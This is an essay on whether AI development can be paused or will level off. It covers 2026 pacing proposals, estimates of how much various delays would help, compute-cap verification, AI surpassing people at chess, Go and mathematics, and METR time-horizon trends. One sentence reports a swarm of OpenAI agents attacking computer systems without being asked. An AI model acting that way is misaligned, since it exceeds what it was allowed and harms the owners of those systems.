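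Ord gives human cloning as an example of something people could do but have chosen not to. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, yet nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries forbid it, but the United States has no federal law against it. Ord argues that most researchers don't want to do it. He says the same of genetic enhancement, which early twentieth-century intellectuals expected everyone to adopt once the science allowed it.

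Moral objections were probably the main reason scientists held back from cloning people, but the danger also discouraged them. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a scientist who tried to clone people would risk many miscarriages and unhealthy babies. Nobody knows whether the norm against human cloning would survive if cloning became safe. The norm against enhancement has already begun to weaken, as some American companies sell tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence.

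Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people often hold back from developing valuable technologies. Hardly any country alters people's genes, although doing so could make it more competitive and no treaty coordinates this restraint. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, people can be slow to develop something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed that mould affected bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

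Her examples are good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they can refuse one forever. The vaccine trials resumed, and penicillin became one of the most widely used drugs in the world. Human cloning is a better example of a lasting limit, but it is less tempting than AI because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait more than twenty years for any benefit, while a better AI model can make money within weeks.

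Aguirre adds that armies have chosen never to breed genetically engineered soldiers, without anyone having to stop them. He admits that outside attempts to stop a major power from developing something it strongly wants have a poor record. A moral norm would therefore work best if the American and Chinese governments, and their researchers, decided they didn't want superintelligence.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

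Some of the people building AI want to be able to slow it down. On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had signed an open letter to the American government. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's, Jared Kaplan. The employees asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not call for a slowdown to begin.

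Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Ord expects agreement to become easier as AI's dangers become visible, and Amodei's reaction is a small example of that. But Amodei didn't want to halt training. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

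In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

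Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and will give the company time to improve security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial in such a close race.

Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next model will probably have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the next model will benefit from any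 better methods its researchers find.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that such waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than 15% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable.

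| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
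| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to a runaway acceleration of AI research | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates don't confirm one another, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. If large training runs matter more than they do in the model, Anthropic's delay could amount to weeks instead of days, but that would still be far too short to determine whether AI stays limited.

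Another idea is to set limits by ability. Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

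### Rivals, falling costs and verification

Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop alone. If the leading company stopped forever and a rival three months behind carried on at the same speed, superintelligence would arrive three months later. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban in the United States alone might delay superintelligence by about a year. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and chips.

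Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks this isn't enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress and the American lead is far shorter. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

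Aguirre thinks both countries could want to stop if they came to see the race as unwinnable. He compares this with the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union recognised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. The comparison works only if leaders think superintelligence is about as dangerous as nuclear war. A leader who agrees with Amodei that careful developers can make the risks very small has a strong reason to keep going.

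Each side would also need to know that the other was keeping its word. Ord thinks people give up on this too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to saw bombers in half and leave the pieces where the other side could see them from above. He suggests that the United States and China could similarly destroy equal amounts of computing power. Auditing might also work. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra checks could keep errors in companies' disclosures to about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat.

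More efficient training is a bigger problem, because it reduces the number of chips a cheat would need. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about three months on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a typical working speed. Aguirre cites a finding that image-recognition programs needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If that also held for the most capable AI, the same result would need only about 300 chips after five years, and these would be far easier to hide.

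Aguirre's cap may already be too high. When he proposed 10²⁷ operations in March 2025, no AI system had used that much. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that amount, so the cap would have allowed them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Aguirre expected that governments might have to lower the cap, and he admits that caps will become harder to maintain.

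### What an indefinite limit would require

Grace argues that a delay can be worthwhile even if it can't last forever. A ten-year delay could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare. But AI would stay limited only if the delay never ended, which is much harder to achieve.

Suppose a worldwide moratorium has a 2% chance of failing each year. It then has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. If the risk never falls, the moratorium will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the yearly risk halved every ten years, the moratorium would have about a 67% chance of never failing.

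Cheaper chips and better methods would raise the yearly risk, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies. To keep it falling, governments would have to lower the caps repeatedly, bring in every country that became able to build superintelligence, and perhaps restrict research into more efficient methods. Ord suggests they could also control the machines that make advanced chips, which come from only a few companies.

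Ord thinks a long moratorium might come to seem normal and discourage people from investing in the banned technology, which would make the moratorium easier to maintain. But he also notes that computing power could pile up while many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended.

Ord and Aguirre both propose limits that people could later lift. Aguirre would let humanity choose to go further once it understood AI well enough and had discussed the decision worldwide. If researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe, the main reason for the moratorium would disappear. The limit would therefore last indefinitely only if nobody ever found such a way, or if people kept refusing superintelligence for another reason, such as not wanting machines to replace them.

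## What has happened when AI reached human ability

If human ability were a natural stopping point for AI, progress should slow once a system is about as good as the people it learned from. Board games are the easiest place to look for a slowdown, because they have clear winners and AI passed the best players years ago. Mathematics is a more recent test. It is much harder to tell whether AI has passed anyone in philosophy or experimental design.

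### Chess, draughts and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest rating any person had reached at 2882. The first complete chess program, from about 1957, played at roughly beginner level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is better overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the date when computers surpassed the best human players, because a program called Rybka reached 2902 that year. Computers took about 49 years to go from the bottom of the human range to the top.

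Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed people. They gained about 47 rating points a year, compared with about 43 a year before, and by July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. These figures are rough, since the 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph and modern programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs. Still, they show no sign of the slowdown that a serious barrier at human level should cause.

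Two companion pages, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, found similar histories:

| Game | Beginner level | Better than any person | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play in 2007 |
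| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Still improving in 2020 |

Draughts has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than perfect play. The best human players seem to have come fairly close to it. Marion Tinsley, the greatest of them, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. Programs still passed the best people, then kept improving for 13 years until they reached perfect play.

These histories are also evidence about how long AI might take to cross the human range. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander says he was once convinced by an argument that AI would go very quickly from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. He changed his mind when he saw that chess programs had taken about fifty years. The time varies a lot between tasks. AI Impacts found that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional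 level at the video game StarCraft, but only three to go from untrained to trained human level at labelling photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Chess is a weak test of whether AI gets stuck at the level of its teachers, because most chess programs had no teachers. Programmers wrote rules for judging a position, and the computer searched millions of positions. There is no reason to expect such a program's improvement to slow at human level. Go is a better test, because the programs that surpassed people were learning systems.

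### Learning without human games

AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, started with human teachers. It learned from records of games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind then removed the teachers. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules and played at random. It improved by repeating four steps:

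1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore what could happen next. It usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the winner more accurately.

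A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Human games had been a useful shortcut for the original AlphaGo, but they weren't necessary.

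Such programs were better than people overall, but not in every situation. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which learned Go in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The program showed that KataGo often failed to detect the danger when an opponent slowly surrounded a ring-shaped group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo had probably encountered few such positions in training, because it played against itself and its own moves rarely led to them.

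### How imitators can beat their teachers

A language model's first stage of training is much more like copying human experts than like playing against itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to copy people can outperform them.

The researchers trained small models on games from the chess website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning. The models then played the chess program Stockfish at three of its easier settings, with 100 games at each. A model lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

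The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the possible points, so the model trained on the weakest players had become far better than any of them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players it was trained on.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses between possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. At lower temperatures it plays the most popular move more often, and close to zero it almost always plays that move, so its choice in each position is something like a majority vote among the players.

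Suppose that 40% of players would find the best move in a certain position, and the other 60% would split evenly among six different blunders. Lowering the temperature to *T* means raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescaling so they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.25, 98% of the time. The model's knowledge of chess is the same at every setting, but a lower temperature makes it less likely to copy mistakes that few players share.

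Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if it learns equally from all of them, because its results are then an average of theirs. They also found that most of the benefit of lowering the temperature comes from a small number of positions. It raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one terrible move. They make these mistakes in different places, so a vote among the players removes many of the mistakes.

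Voting makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players would fall into a trap and 40% would avoid it, a model at a very low temperature falls into it every time. Voting also helps less when the players already tend to agree. The researchers think this is why the third model failed, since the moves in its training games were less varied.

The experiment shows that an imitator can outperform the people it copies, but not that imitation leads to superintelligence. A rating of 1500 is roughly average for a player. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions" beyond a human expert.

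*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides averaging for an imitator to improve on its teachers: skill selection and skill generalisation. In skill selection, the model uses whichever expert's knowledge fits the question, so it can match a cardiologist on hearts and a lawyer on contracts. In skill generalisation, it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. This could produce discoveries, since a chemist may have half of an idea and a geologist the other half. But the researchers studied skill generalisation with simulated experts and a small artificial set of facts, which is very different from real research.

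### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. AI therefore crossed nearly the whole range of the test in 14 months, while chess programs took almost half a century to cross the range of human ability.

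A test like this can't show that AI is better than the mathematicians who wrote it, because they knew the answers. Problems that experts had tried and failed to solve are better evidence. AI solved several famous ones in the autumn of 2026 and also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

One discovery concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The problem is to determine whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. According to the exponential time hypothesis, any method's running time for the hardest cases must keep doubling each time the number of choices grows by some fixed amount. Many other results depended on this hypothesis. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it by finding methods whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal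 Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had simpler proofs within days. People could therefore understand the discovery even though they had not made it.

OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement of something, improving slightly on what the standard quick methods guarantee is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

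The Navier–Stokes problem differed in how much labour it took. The question is whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down by producing infinite speeds. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to show that the equations can break down if a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. People disagree about how much of the method was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

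Human ability was not a barrier for AI in mathematics. AI can't have reached these results by taking a majority vote of mathematicians, because no majority knew the answers. It may have reached some of them by combining ideas from distant parts of mathematics, but Moshkovitz's comment suggests that at least one needed something more original.

### Why a reliable check helps so much

All these mathematical results had proofs that a computer could check, and this may have been essential. With a proof checker, even a very unreliable model can produce excellent results. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. In 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average ten times. The checker finds the correct proofs and discards the rest.

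Suppose ten of 10,000 possible research strategies are good, and the only check is a judge who approves every good strategy but also 1% of the bad ones. The judge approves the ten good strategies and about 100 bad ones, so an approved strategy picked at random has about a one in eleven chance of being good. That is much better than one in 1,000, but few people would commit a laboratory's budget at those odds.

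If the judge wrongly approved only one bad answer in 10,000, about ten of the eleven approved strategies would be good. So AI needs very good judgement, but not perfect proof, to do well at hard-to-check work. As it gets better at recognising good answers, it gains more from making a huge number of attempts.

AI can also learn judgement from results that arrive late, as long as it gets enough of them. During a game of Go, nobody can prove that a quiet move in the middle of the board is good, and the result may be 100 moves away. AlphaGo Zero still learned excellent judgement about such moves by playing millions of games and finding out who won each one. Finding a long proof similarly requires good guesses about which ideas to pursue, well before there is anything for a computer to check. The difficulty with Ord's cafés is getting enough results to learn from.

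### Work with no quick check

In software, AI can be much better at the parts of a job that are easy to check than at the parts that are hard to check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked, but the projects couldn't use it as it was because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was generally of poor quality. Automatic marking missed these faults because it only checked whether the code worked. Agents have become much better since then, but the difference between passing a test and doing a job well still matters.

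METR measured work of this kind again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI usually matches or beats the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. AI is also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but it still fell short on the two judgement tasks, which were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

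Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but that METR rated the best recent ones as borderline acceptable. The two judgments may concern different qualities, since a design can be competent without being one that a busy researcher would want to build.

METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they judge by specialist standards. Most people couldn't design a useful evaluation either. The result suggests that AI is worse than the best people at this job, but it doesn't show how AI compares with a typical graduate given the same instructions. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said understanding this properly would take much more work.

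Testing judgement poses a deeper problem. Suppose researchers measure how well a model scores philosophical arguments by comparing its scores with those of expert philosophers. A model wiser than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it, so the test can show that a model is worse than the experts but not that it is better.

Go provides an example of what the test would miss. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and a panel of professionals marking the moves might well have given it a low score. AlphaGo won the game and players came to admire the move, but philosophy has no final score that could prove such a panel wrong.

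### Two explanations of the same record

AI has clearly passed the best people at several games and at proving some kinds of theorem, but not at work that depends on hard-to-check judgement. One explanation is that AI's judgement is a few years behind. On this lag view, human ability isn't a barrier in any field, and AI will pass people at designing research as it passed them at chess. Todd, for example, claims that AI is only a couple of years behind at hard-to-check work. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier similarly expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research eventually, although journals now receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

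The other explanation is that AI surpasses people only where its answers can be checked without relying on human judgment. On this view, training a model on people's opinions can make it about as good as those people, but not much better. Proof checkers and the rules of Go allow AI to keep improving because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

AI has so far progressed fastest where developers could check its work automatically. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning in which models had no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't concentrated their trial-and-error training on this kind of set-up. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it might reflect what developers chose to work on rather than what was possible.

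Naam's figures could also favour the checking view. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work with the length that benchmark scores suggest. The benchmark length is 33 times longer than the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than Google's. He also says the gap is growing, while a simple lag would keep it steady or let it shrink. But the benchmark lengths are estimated from a general index of AI ability, and the OpenAI trend he relies on covers only June to October, which is too short to settle the matter.

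The two views make different predictions for the next few years:

| | Lag view | Checking view |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff start using AI designs, then prefer them to their own | AI designs become as good as the staff's, then improve slowly |
| Choosing research problems | Mathematicians increasingly work on questions that AI proposed | AI mostly answers questions that people chose |
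| Business strategy | AI passes good managers as general ability rises | AI passes them only if developers find realistic simulations or quick measures of success |
| Gap between checkable and other work | Steady or shrinking | Growing |

Both views predict that AI will soon get better at designing evaluations, because it is still worse at this than the people who judge it. If METR's staff find an AI design useful in 2027, that will be good evidence against the view that AI can't learn judgement at all, but it won't show which of these two views is right. They differ on what happens after AI reaches the judges' level, which the judges' own scores can't measure.

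Researchers could measure it by asking models and experts to propose research projects, carrying out a random selection from each group without revealing who proposed them, and seeing after a few years which led to more discoveries. METR could similarly build some evaluations designed by AI and others designed by its staff, and see which better predict how models behave later. If AI's proposals did much better than the experts' even though experts had given them lower scores, that would be strong evidence against the checking view.

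Until somebody does this, the record of AI passing people only in checkable fields is weaker support for the checking view than it seems. In a field without a good check, people would also find it hard to notice that AI had passed them, so the clear victories would all be in checkable fields under either view. The more useful evidence is that models still make obvious mistakes of judgement, which experts can recognise without waiting years. Those mistakes show that AI has not yet passed the best people at this kind of work, but they don't show that it will stop when it reaches them.

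## Whether the measured trend is levelling off

If AI progress were stalling, measurements of AI's ability would rise more slowly with each new model and eventually flatten. People checking for a slowdown usually use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which takes a much less favourable view.

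### From task times to a time horizon

METR can't observe a time horizon directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how it estimates one:

1. METR collects tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. For most of 2026 it used 228 of them, nearly all in software.
2. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure.
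3. An AI agent attempts every task several times. METR normally runs six attempts and checks them for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The left side of the equation is then zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β.

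GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes is for 50% success. Its horizon for 80% success was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong. A curve through both points, with a β of about 0.56, gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

### How fast the horizon has grown

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

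Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the whole trend with more tasks and got 196 days. That figure is an average over all the years since 2019, so it doesn't show a slowdown. By November the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues, which meant horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

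Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to forecasts. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take about 22 months, so AI would have an even chance of completing a year-long task in autumn 2028. At seven months each, it would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

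Both dates are later if the required success rate is higher. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If later models have the same gap, then at the faster growth rate, 80% success on year-long tasks would come about nine months after 50% success. At the slower rate, it would come about 17 months after. All these dates assume that growth stays exponential.

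### A curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂), where σ(*x*) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

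In this formula, *h* is the horizon and *d* is the release date. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling. The other two numbers set the curve's steepness and its turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling. Monthly gains grow until that point and shrink afterwards.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a sigmoid and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. METR measured horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the leading models released on either side of that date. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling of the fitted curve between three and four hours.

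Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising the squared error in minutes, which gave the newest models most of the influence over it. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while a 100% error on a two-minute horizon is only two minutes. After squaring, the first error counts 36 times as much. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues accept that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

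METR has a more general objection to fitting sigmoids. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. The percentage by which a sigmoid falls below the exponential it started as equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At a horizon of one hour, the shortfall is 1% if the ceiling is 100 hours and 0.1% if it is 1,000 hours. Nobody can measure a time horizon anywhere near that precisely.

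METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and this objection weakens that reason too. A sigmoid is only one doubling behind the exponential even at its turning point. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI could be halfway to its ceiling and the data would look the same as if the latest model had come out 3.6 months late.

### One sigmoid for each technology

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why AI might level off after years of apparently exponential growth. They treat ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI introduced this with o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula is:

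horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues model base models and reasoning with separate sigmoids. They multiply the two because reasoning is of little use to a weak base model but makes a strong one much better. In the best fit, the turning point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A series of such technologies can look like a single exponential. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new technology makes the horizon 16 times longer over two years and then stops helping, and that another arrives just as it stops. Sixteenfold growth is four doublings, so the horizon doubles every six months for as long as new technologies keep arriving. A logarithmic chart of the total alone would show a straight line, with no warning before the first gap between technologies.

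Ge and colleagues proved a more general result for any fixed number of evenly spaced sigmoids multiplied together. Growth is exponential until the first turning point. It then continues at a falling rate as one technology after another flattens, and stops once the last has flattened.

The theorem fits METR's data less well than their two-part formula does. With a fixed set of technologies that have all been improving from the start, the growth rate can only fall, but the measured rate has risen. The two-part formula allows a rise because the "1 +" in it means that reasoning makes almost no difference while it is close to zero, then speeds up growth once it becomes useful.

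They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. In their model, ability levels off unless there is another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and they left it to others to judge whether one will come. People who don't trust anyone's judgement on that could instead use Alexander's estimate, based on Lindy's law, of a 22% chance that the current trend ends within two years.

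### What later models did

The single sigmoid was wrong before the paper appeared, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the curve's fitted ceiling. METR added Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, to its chart on 19 December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the same figure. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

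| Model | METR added it | Time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Original set |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Original set |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Larger set |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

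The two-part model also did badly. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then fell below it. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches about five hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached more than twice that in February. By November, the best models had time horizons almost four times the seven hours that the old exponential trend implied. The exponential and sigmoid projections were both too low, the sigmoid by much more.

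Part of the rise since January 2026 could come from changes in the tasks. METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and it added longer tasks for the November update.

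Errors in the human times affect the length of a horizon more than its growth rate. If every time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if only the long tasks had inflated times. If those times were all double their true values, the true horizon in November would be 13.5 hours instead of 27, and the average doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2, which is still shorter than seven months. The November horizon would fall to the sigmoid's ceiling only if METR had overestimated the long tasks' times about eightfold. In any case, Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling on the original tasks.

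The predicted 2025 plateau didn't happen, but the idea behind it could still be right. If progress depends on a series of technologies, a new one may have arrived in 2026, or reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fit suggested. A supporter could give either explanation after any surprise, so testing the idea requires someone to predict which technology will soon stop producing gains, and at roughly what level. A slowdown that began this autumn can't be ruled out yet either, because so far it would look like a short delay.

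### Whether an hour is always the same size

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

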